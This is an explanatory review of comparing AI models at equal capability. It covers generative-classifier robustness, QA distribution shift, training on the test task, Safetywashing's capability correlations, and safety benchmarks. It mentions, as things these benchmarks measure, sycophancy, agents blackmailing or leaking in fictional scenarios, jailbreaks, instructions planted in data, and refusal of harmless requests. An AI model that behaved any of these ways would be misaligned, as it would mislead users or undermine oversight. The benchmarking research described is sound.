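Moving an ordinary model's decision threshold is often enough to raise its worst-group accuracy while lowering its average accuracy. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic, and a model's scores average 2 for toxic comments and 0 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The threshold with the highest average accuracy is about 2.1, which classifies 93% of all comments correctly but only 46% of the toxic ones. A threshold of 1 classifies 84% of each group correctly. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces average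 accuracy by 9 points and raises accuracy on toxic comments by 38, although the model's scores stay the same.

Leaving p(y) out of Bayes' rule has this effect. The general method includes p(y), but the procedure that Li, Kumar and Pathak describe for text picks the label with the highest p(x|y), as if toxic and harmless comments were equally common. The omission may matter little in practice, since a long comment's likelihoods under the two labels can differ by far more than the factor of 9 in the example. A fair test would vary the threshold of every discriminative model and compare worst-group accuracy at 79.8% ID accuracy.

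### Controls for objective, size and architecture

In the cleanest control, Li, Kumar and Pathak trained the same language-model architecture, with the same number of parameters, in three ways on CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when the model learned p(y|x), 35.4% when it also learned general text prediction, p(x), and 61.4% when it learned p(x|y). Learning to model text is therefore unlikely to explain the gain on its own. However, ID accuracy still differed by almost 12 points, and the discriminative version was a weak baseline, since the encoder in the main comparison reached 53.3% worst-group accuracy.

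They also tracked gradients, the corrections each example produces during training. Gradients on the majority group soon fell to nearly zero in the discriminative model but not in the generative one. This fits the proposed explanation, but a generative model can always make an example slightly more probable, so its gradients could persist even if it were learning nothing useful about toxicity.

Model size is harder to rule out as an explanation for the image results. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters, while ResNet-50 has 26 million. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds and Camelyon17, and on FMoW only the step from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 helped, but even the largest, ResNet-152, has only about 60 million parameters. On CivilComments the generative model was the smaller one (42 million against 67 million), so size cannot explain that result.

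The diffusion models also took as input images compressed by an encoder pretrained on other images. When Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced the encoder with a simple compression fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still far above that of the ResNets. On Camelyon17, OOD accuracy rose from 90.8% to 93.8%.

Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, removed much of the difference in architecture by using transformers of similar size throughout. Besides the diffusion transformer DiT, they tested RandAR, which cuts a picture into 256 coded pieces and predicts them one at a time. RandAR can do this in any order, so they averaged its log-likelihoods over 20 random orders. The results for the larger models, in the same format as before, are:

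| Model | Camelyon17 | CelebA | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, standard training | 95.4 / 53.8 | 93.9 / 35.9 | 30.4 / 14.0 |
| Vision transformer, rebalanced | 95.2 / 54.3 | 91.4 / 45.3 | 27.9 / 13.0 |
| DiT (diffusion) | 99.5 / 52.5 | 90.4 / 59.6 | 58.4 / 27.4 |
| RandAR | 99.6 / 76.3 | 92.0 / 63.9 | 56.7 / 27.3 |

CelebA gives the best evidence for generative training. RandAR and the rebalanced transformer differ by only 0.6 points in ID accuracy but by 18.6 points in worst-group accuracy. But the rebalanced ResNet from the earlier study outperformed both models on both measures, so good worst-group accuracy does not require a generative objective.

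On Camelyon17, DiT's accuracy at the new hospital is close to chance, despite 99.5% ID accuracy. This diffusion model does not show the 12.5-point gain that Li, Kumar and Pathak found on that dataset. On FMoW, both generative models have roughly twice the transformers' worst-region accuracy, but transformers trained from scratch do badly on this dataset. The standard ResNet in the earlier study matched DiT's worst-region accuracy of 27.5%, with ID accuracy 7 points lower.

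### A toy case

Li, Kumar and Pathak used artificial data to study when the generative approach wins. The label y is +1 or −1, and each example has three kinds of feature:

- The core feature is y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, so it is enough to classify almost perfectly.
- The spurious feature is y · B in 90% of examples and −y · B in the rest, where B sets its strength.
- Another 1,024 features are pure noise, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

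The discriminative method is logistic regression without regularisation. On data that a straight boundary can separate, it tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The generative method is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a bell curve to each class, with separate centres μ₊ and μ₋ but a shared covariance matrix Σ. Its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The two methods had about the same ID accuracy. LDA was equally accurate on the majority and the minority, the examples where the spurious feature points to the wrong class. Logistic regression was much worse on the minority. It gave the spurious feature substantial weight until it had thousands of training examples, while LDA gave it almost none with as few as 16.

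The formula for w shows why, since these features vary independently within a class and each ideal weight is therefore the distance between the class centres divided by the variance. For the core feature, this is 2 / 0.0225 ≈ 89. With B = 1, the spurious feature averages +0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other, with a variance of 0.36, so its weight is 1.6 / 0.36 ≈ 4.4. LDA relies almost entirely on the core feature because that feature is more consistent, and the weights do not depend on which feature is labelled spurious.

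Raising the core feature's standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6 removes this protection. The core weight falls to 2 / 0.36 ≈ 5.6, barely more than the spurious weight. Even with unlimited data, LDA would then classify only 63% of minority examples correctly, compared with 95% using the core feature alone. In the simulations, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ID and OOD data after this change. The ideal weights explain why LDA starts using the shortcut, but not why logistic regression does better, which also depends on how each method performs with limited data.

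Li, Kumar and Pathak then varied B and the noise, with 32 training examples, and mapped which method won. They call the map a generalisation phase diagram:

| Conditions | Better on ID data | Better on OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | Generative | Generative |
| Weak noise | Discriminative | Discriminative |
| Moderate noise and a sufficiently strong spurious feature | Discriminative | Generative |
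| Very rare | Generative | Discriminative |

They place Waterbirds and FMoW in the first row, CelebA and CivilComments in the third, and Camelyon17 on the border between the two. But they chose these positions from the results on each dataset, because nobody knows how to measure B or the noise in real photographs. So developers cannot yet use the diagram to choose a method in advance.

### ImageNet-A again

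The earlier study by Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues is the source of the idea that diffusion classifiers have effective robustness. They used a DiT trained only on ImageNet and reported a ρ of 15 to 25 points on ImageNet-A. Two of their discriminative models have almost the same ID accuracy (all values are percentages):

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
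| Diffusion classifier | 77.5 | 64.6 | 20.0 | 32.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7 | 65.5 | 4.7 | 39.1 |
| ViT-L/32 (transformer) | 77.9 | 64.4 | 11.9 | 32.1 |

The diffusion classifier leads only on ImageNet-A, where its lead over the transformer is about half its lead over the ResNet. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because ImageNet-A was filtered using a ResNet-50.

Sudakov and colleagues tested two sizes of DiT, which scored 13.3% and 15.3% on ImageNet-A with ID accuracies of about 77%. These scores are much closer to the transformer's 11.9%. They measured ID accuracy on 2,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about one point, and a one-point difference in ID accuracy can correspond to a difference of three or four points on ImageNet-A. DiT's remaining lead is therefore too small to count as evidence that it is more robust.

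The same study also compares its largest RandAR model with DINOv2, a discriminative model that learns features without labels. This pair is more closely matched, with ID accuracies of 81.3% for RandAR and 81.9% for DINOv2. DINOv2 scores 13 points higher on ImageNet-A, while RandAR scores 5.4 points higher on ImageNet-R and 15.5 points higher under Gaussian noise.

Generative classifiers also differ greatly in robustness. VAR, which predicts an image from coarse to fine, and LlamaGen, which predicts it row by row, had similar in-distribution accuracies (65.6% and 64.0%), but under Gaussian noise VAR scored 13.7% and LlamaGen 35.8%. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, likewise did not find that their VAR-based classifier had the robustness reported for diffusion models. Learning p(x|y) is therefore not enough by itself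 to make a classifier robust.

The same seems to hold for text. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers from scratch on nine datasets and measured what share of the words they could delete before performance fell by 10%. For the largest models, the limit was 38% for a generative language model, 51% for a discriminative encoder and 54% for a text diffusion model. Robustness to deleted words is different from robustness to spurious correlations, so these results limit the claim about generative classifiers without contradicting the CivilComments result.

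### Shapes, textures and backgrounds

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested large text-to-image models as zero-shot classifiers on pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 99% for Google's Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, which is not a diffusion model. People averaged 96%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 21%.

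Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that these models differ from the ResNet in training data, size and text encoder as well as in objective. They also found that part of the effect does not require a generative model. A ResNet-50 trained and tested with diffusion-style noise had a shape bias of 78%, probably because noise hides fine texture more than overall shape.

The ResNet's accuracy on 17 OOD test sets fell from 56% to 43%, so a preference for shape is not the same as robustness. Similarly, using 80 prompts instead of one lowered CLIP's shape bias from 80% to 57% but raised its OOD accuracy from 55% to 71%, matching Imagen's.

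Having to model the whole picture may even be a weakness when most of the picture is background. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, compared a Stable Diffusion classifier with OpenCLIP, using the same text encoder but different training data. They changed the backgrounds of pictures from 20 classes:

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
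| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Fathi and colleagues conclude that the diffusion classifier relies far more on backgrounds than OpenCLIP does. Much of the difference between the two in the second and third rows comes from the diffusion classifier's lower starting accuracy. On the probit scale, conflicting colours lower its accuracy by 0.64 and OpenCLIP's by 0.56, and conflicting textures lower them by 0.77 and 0.68. The gap is much larger when the background is removed, which lowers the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 0.48 probits and OpenCLIP's by only 0.06. The scoring rule is a plausible cause, since it adds up errors over the whole picture and a large background contributes more to the total than a small object.

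## Language models: robustness and safety scores at equal capability

A language model has no obvious in-distribution accuracy. Developers train it on text from many sources and people use it for thousands of tasks, so anyone comparing two models has to decide what to hold equal. Researchers have used the score on one reference dataset, the amount of training compute, or a general score built from many benchmarks.

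### Question answering

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied effective robustness to text. They tested more than 350 models on answering questions about a given passage. The ID test was SQuAD, which is built from Wikipedia articles. The 15 OOD datasets drew on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts, medical articles, film plots and other sources. The score was F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

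The models ranged from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They also differed in how the researchers prepared them for the task:

- Full fine-tuning updates all the weights on SQuAD's training questions and adds a layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage.
- Prompt fine-tuning updates the weights without adding a layer, and the model writes its answer as text.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small number of weights.
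- In-context learning changes no weights and puts one or more solved examples in front of the question.
- Zero-shot models receive only the passage and the question.

Awadalla and colleagues fitted the baseline curve to the fully fine-tuned models. Zero-shot and in-context models scored well above it on average across the OOD datasets. The best fully fine-tuned model and the best in-context model scored about equally on OOD questions, although the fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. A user with unfamiliar questions would therefore get no better accuracy from the in-context model, despite its higher ρ.

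Parameter-efficient methods, which train fewer weights, gave about the same robustness as full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on only a few examples put models above the baseline if they learned to write their answers as text, but models with the extra layer stayed near it. For two GPT models, raising the number of examples from 16 to 1,024 improved the SQuAD score and reduced ρ. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet has a similar effect.

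Two training methods designed to increase robustness made no noticeable difference, and neither did model size. Three kinds of transformer also had about the same ρ after full fine-tuning, but they had been pretrained on different collections of text, so an effect of architecture could have cancelled an effect of data.

The objection that Shi and colleagues raised about CLIP can also be raised against the advantage of zero-shot models, since SQuAD is in-distribution only for models trained on it. Fine-tuning teaches a model the usual length of SQuAD's answers and where they tend to stop, which raises its F1 score. A zero-shot model with the same SQuAD score may therefore be better at reading comprehension. Awadalla and colleagues did not use a second in-distribution test that could separate this difference in reading ability from robustness.

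The average also hides exceptions. On new Wikipedia articles, all models scored nearly as well as on SQuAD, so there was almost no drop to prevent. On SearchQA, which consists of quiz questions with search results as context, GPT-J and the largest model, OPT 175B, were the only zero-shot and in-context models to keep their advantage. On DROP, the scores of fine-tuned models rose slowly with SQuAD score up to about 70 and quickly after that, so a single line fits them poorly.

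### Practice on the task

Developers also train general models for the tasks in popular benchmarks, to different degrees and often without publishing the details. They can include questions with answers in the pre-training text, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark results. Neither method requires the benchmark's own questions, so this training differs from leaking the test set. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studies how it affects comparisons between models.

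They compared 56 base models, meaning models without later training as chat assistants, on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge, and GSM8K of mathematical word problems. They held training computation equal, using the usual estimate

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (pieces of words). For example, Llama 2 70B, with 2 trillion tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B, with 15 trillion tokens, took about 7.2 × 10²³, so the two count as nearly equal even though one has almost nine times as many parameters.

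Their statistical model of accuracy A was

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · R + r

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing and c is the point at which more computation starts to raise accuracy. R is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

To remove differences in earlier exposure to the tasks, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematical problems for GSM8K. Older models improved greatly, some from chance level, and newer ones improved little. The remaining difference between older and newer models was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark. On MMLU, θ was about half a point in favour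 of the older models.

The same training might have suited older models better, and some newer ones did get worse until the researchers lowered the learning rate. To check, they searched for the best learning rate for each newer model and left the older ones unchanged. This moved θ on MMLU only to half a point in favour of the newer models.

Changing the format of the questions gave more direct evidence. On ARC and HellaSwag, a model normally gets credit if it assigns the highest probability to the text of the right answer, and newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with four lettered options, newer models gained a large advantage. On MMLU, replacing the lettered options with the text of the answers removed the newer models' advantage. Much of their lead on MMLU therefore came from skill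 at multiple-choice tests rather than greater knowledge.

Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 outperformed Llama 2 at equal computation, and every Pythia model scored at chance. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Across all 56 models, ranks changed by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU.

The fine-tuning preserved the differences due to scale and made them easier to see, partly because it raised weak models above random guessing. In an experiment on the older models, the R² of a linear fit between log computation and MMLU accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95 after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples.

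The remedy assumes that training on the task has diminishing returns and that every model has received enough of it to reach the plateau. The evaluator also needs suitable data and the ability to fine-tune each model, which rules out many closed ones. The result describes how good models can become with such training, so the original scores are more relevant to someone who will use a model as delivered.

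### A capability score

Many safety tests have no training set, so researchers cannot train every model for them in the same way. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how closely safety scores follow general ability. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety.

They built a capability score in three steps:

1. Put the results in a table B, with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark.
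2. Rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the weights v, with a length of 1, for which the weighted sums of the columns vary most between models. This is the first principal component.

Model i's capability score is the sum over benchmarks j of B_ij · v_j, where B_ij is the model's standardized score on benchmark j and v_j is that benchmark's weight. With two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights are about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both scores 1.41, and a model as far above average on one as it is below average on the other scores 0.

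Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language understanding into a single capability score. For chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the benchmark results. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, Llama-2 7B scored −1.86 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

They then reversed safety benchmark scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and computed each benchmark's rank correlation with the capability score. A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, which is a reference point for judging whether a correlation is high.

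| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in conversation | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Social bias when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
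| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests designed to get past safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias when the text does not give the answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
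| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were strongly correlated with capability. Altering questions to mislead a model did not necessarily weaken the correlation. Scores on AdvGLUE, a set of language tasks altered in this way, had a correlation of 0.66 with capability, compared with 0.62 for the unaltered tasks.

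The choice of formula can decide the result even when the data stay the same. Calibration means that a model is right as often as its stated confidence implies. On MMLU, one measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while another measure, the Brier score, had 0.96. The reason is that the Brier score adds two terms:

Brier = average of (p − c)² + average of p · (1 − p)

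Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that always gives 95% confidence and is right 85% of the time is overconfident, but scores 0.01 + 0.1275 ≈ 0.14 because it is more accurate. Comparing calibration by Brier score would therefore wrongly favor the second model.

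### What a high correlation leaves open

A benchmark can correlate closely with capability and still measure something that matters. People who rely on a model's answers benefit when it repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that such a benchmark may capture a real safety property, but they argue that if the property will improve anyway as models get larger, safety researchers should work on problems that will persist. This is reasonable advice for researchers as long as the trend continues, but it isn't a reason for buyers to ignore the score.

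A high correlation also does not mean that equally capable models are equally safe. If a safety score has a linear correlation of 0.8 with capability, capability accounts for 64% of its variance, and the scores of equally capable models still have a standard deviation 60% as large as that of all models. In vision, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between accuracy on ImageNet-A and accuracy on ImageNet, yet in several of the earlier comparisons transformers scored some points higher on ImageNet-A than convolutional networks with the same ImageNet accuracy.

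Ren and colleagues' method assesses benchmarks. To compare model families, an analyst would have to fit the safety score expected at each level of capability and subtract it from each model's actual score. The difference would be a safety version of ρ.

This step is just as necessary for benchmarks that have a strong negative correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues regard WMDP as unlikely to be used for safetywashing, because more capable models do worse on it. But a weak model scores well on it because it knows little. Testing whether a developer succeeded in removing dangerous knowledge therefore requires comparing the model with others of equal general capability.

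Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, confirmed parts of this picture with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. The correct answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions is that the text doesn't give enough information, and a model can get this wrong because of bias or poor reasoning. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

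In tests of refusal, by contrast, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and neither rate was just a measure of capability. A fair comparison of two models' refusals needs both rates, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests.

Desai and colleagues also found that the scoring method matters. Benchmarks in which a language model grades free-form answers resembled each other more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing did. They did not remove the effect of general ability before computing their correlations, but suggested this as future work.

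### Correlations depend on the models

Ren and colleagues based their main results on 26 chat models. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.81 has a rough 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.91, and a correlation of 0.33 has one of −0.07 to 0.64. The true uncertainty is larger, because several models come from the same developers and are not independent. Scores on the benchmarks at the top of the table clearly correlate with capability, but the correlations in the middle are too uncertain for their exact values to be informative.

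Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested language models as agents, which take actions with software tools. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless agent records tended to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). When the researchers added models to make 18, the correlation disappeared (+0.02). They then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

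Capability correlations changed in the same way. The correlation between a knowledge score, built from MMLU and GPQA (difficult science questions), and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 on 21 models and −0.16 on 40. The interval for the change included zero, so the change could be due to chance. Desai and colleagues' main findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024, which offers some reassurance about broader patterns.

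Wang and colleagues also show how far a safety score can depend on its formula. One of their benchmarks, R-Judge, contains records of agents' actions, of which 52.7% are unsafe, and models have to say which. Its headline number is again an F1 score, this time for finding the unsafe records. A program that answers "unsafe" every time finds all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, so its F1 is

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

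Five of the 21 real models scored lower. F1 scores correlated with MMLU at 0.76, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16. R-Judge can therefore seem to track capability or not, depending on which measure an analyst reports.

### Developers compared at similar capability

The same study comes closest to comparing the safety of model families at equal capability, with the developer as the family. In the table, higher is safer and 1 is the maximum. GPQA accuracy, as reported by the developers, stands in for capability:

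| Model | GPQA | Resisting instructions planted in data | Avoiding harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Haiku | 33.3% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 33.2% | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 49.1% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.0% | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50.3% | 0.94 | 0.42 |

Claude-3-Haiku and Mixtral-8x22B have equal scores on GPQA and the first safety test but differ widely on the second. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-nano are also equal on GPQA, but they differ widely on the first safety test and not on the second. GPQA ability cannot explain either difference, and no single safety score would describe both.

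Wang and colleagues made the comparison more systematically, with more models and two other safety tests. After adjusting for the knowledge score, they still found sizeable differences between developers. The effect size was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks, where 1 would mean that the developer accounts for all the remaining differences in rank. The effect size for jailbreaks stayed between 0.41 and 0.69 when they left out one developer at a time.

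These figures are good evidence that safety training can make models with similar knowledge score differently, but they are little evidence of agents' practical skill. In the test of harmful tasks, an agent gets the same credit for trying and failing as for refusing. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models by GPQA, had the best score (0.89), and it is impossible to tell from the score how much of that was due to incompetence. Each model also took each test only once, and most developers contributed only a few models.

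### Consistency at near-equal accuracy

Recent models answer simple questions so well that the differences between them look trivial. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 of these models were also consistent. They wrote 136 families of four questions. The questions in a family call for the same skill, such as counting objects in a picture, but differ in names, order or layout. At least three of four people had solved the first question of every family.

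Each model answered every question six times. The headline consistency score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times. A single mistake lowers this score sharply. A model that is right on five of six tries at a question has a single-try accuracy of 83% but scores 33% on that question, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four of the six tries avoid the mistake.

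| Model and reasoning effort | Single-try accuracy | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, highest | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, highest | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 94.1% | 76.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 94.0% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points in single-try accuracy and by 29.4 points in consistency. Kelly and colleagues explain that the gap should widen in this way when small error rates compound. If a model failed the same questions every time, and its failures were spread randomly over the families, its consistency would equal its accuracy to the fourth power, which is 91% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 69% for Claude Opus 5.5. If every answer were an independent draw, consistency would equal accuracy to the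 sixteenth power, or 70% and 23%. The measured consistency of both models is much closer to the first pair of figures.

Consistency therefore results largely from accuracy here, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found for paraphrased questions. Ranking the 18 models by single-try accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by consistency, except that two neighbouring pairs are swapped. Kelly and colleagues' main measure, the difference between solving a family at least once and solving it every time, does not correct for accuracy. Nearly every model solves every family at least once, so the measure is close to 100% minus the consistency score.

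Differences in consistency are smaller between models with equal accuracy. Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra have the same single-try accuracy and differ by 2.4 points in consistency, well within the margin of error of about six points for each. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort differ by 9.1 points. That difference could be real, since more of Argon's failures fell within the same families, but the margins of error are about seven points each.

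Some of the inconsistency also comes from the questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while all 18 together made only 11 mistakes on the other three questions. A variant that most models fail is probably harder for current models in general.

The selection of questions may have favoured some developers, just as the selection of ImageNet-A's pictures may have favoured transformers. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it. By the end, the panel contained three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Newer models may share their predecessors' mistakes, so the benchmark may contain more errors typical of Google's and Anthropic's models. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, but that does not remove this bias.

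### Reasoning, open-weight, diffusion and state-space models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kelly and colleagues ran the same models at different levels of reasoning effort, which allows a rough comparison at equal accuracy. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 63.1% to 80.5%, but it also raised single-try accuracy from 90.9% to 95.6%. At low effort, Carbon had nearly the same accuracy and consistency as Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort. GPT-6 Astra at low effort matched GPT-6.1 Sol at its highest effort in accuracy (96.1%) and was slightly more consistent (80.9% against 79.1%).

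Reasoning therefore seems mostly to move models along the trend between accuracy and consistency. The comparison of Argon with GPT-6.1 Sol is evidence against this. The pairs also differ in developer or version, as well as in reasoning effort. The gain in consistency depends heavily on the task. For Carbon, the higher effort added 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions and 3.1 on visual ones.

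Nobody appears to have compared the safety of reasoning models and other models matched on a capability score, or to have done the same for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones. Wang and colleagues tested both open-weight and closed models but grouped them by developer. In the table of models with similar GPQA scores, the open-weight Qwen-2.5-72B is close to the closed GPT-4.1-nano on one safety test and ahead on the other, while the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B is far behind on the first. With so few models, the differences between developers are large enough to produce or hide a difference between open and closed models.

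The closest evidence for diffusion language models is Kasa and colleagues' experiment with deleted words, but they measured each model's drop relative to its own starting performance and did not compare models at equal accuracy. There seems to be no comparison of safety or robustness at equal capability for state-space language models. A convincing one would need a state-space model and a transformer with the same training text and safety training.

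## Interpretability at equal performance

Some researchers compare models by how easily people can explain what happens inside them. A weak model may be easier to explain because it does less. As an extreme example, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Softmax Linear Units* that a linear regression used in place of a neural network would be highly interpretable but would probably perform very poorly.

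For language models, researchers usually hold the pretraining loss equal. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token of a text, so a lower loss is better. Interpretability has no standard measure, but most studies do one of three things:

- They show people the inputs that most activate a unit, such as a neuron, and ask whether a single concept explains them.
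- They let a person or a language model study some of these inputs, then predict which other inputs will activate the unit.
- They search for the smallest part of a network that can still perform a task, called a circuit, and count its components.

### Softmax linear units

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried to discourage this by replacing the usual activation function, GELU, with the softmax linear unit:

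SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

Large activations suppress smaller ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A concept concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but one spread over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength. Training therefore favors giving important concepts their own neurons.

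Used alone, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation largely fixed this, and the new models performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size, up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Both kinds of model used the same training settings, which had not been tuned for SoLU.

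At equal loss, SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and ordinary models seemed better at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Most other results were similar.

Some of the researchers rated the interpretability of 60 neurons from each model at five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading passages that strongly activated it, and called it interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the interpretable share rose from about 35% to about 60%. With 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. This 9-point difference is about one standard error for samples of 60, so it could easily be chance. The larger gain is more convincing because it appeared at four sizes.

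However, Elhage and colleagues worried that SoLU had partly hidden the complexity. Layer normalisation cancels any change in overall scale, so if SoLU shrinks a concept that is spread over many neurons, the normalisation can enlarge it again for later layers to use. The raters saw only activations from before the normalisation. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found that many more of its weak activations came from unrelated text after normalisation. This check was informal and not blinded, but it is consistent with the finding that normalisation also restored the lost performance.

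The researchers later added a warning about the ratings. A neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active. SoLU is designed to make strong activations cleaner, so a test that uses only strong activations favours it.

### Units in more and less accurate vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) studied nine networks whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. They randomly chose 84 units from each network. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that did not, then chose which of two other pictures activated it more. Random guessing would be right half the time. At least 63 people took part for each network, giving more than 130,000 responses in total.

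When the examples were real pictures, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, and their scores did not depend on the network's accuracy. They did worse on ConvNeXt-B and a vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, a much older and smaller network, although most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Matching the networks by accuracy would therefore probably change little on this measure.

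Scores were lower with synthetic pictures, which a program generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible, and they tended to fall as ImageNet accuracy rose. But researchers had developed the method for generating these pictures mainly on GoogLeNet, so it may suit that network best. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the method's most important settings for each network, which reduces this bias but may not remove it. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored significantly higher with these pictures than an ordinary one, but the two networks are not matched in accuracy, because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

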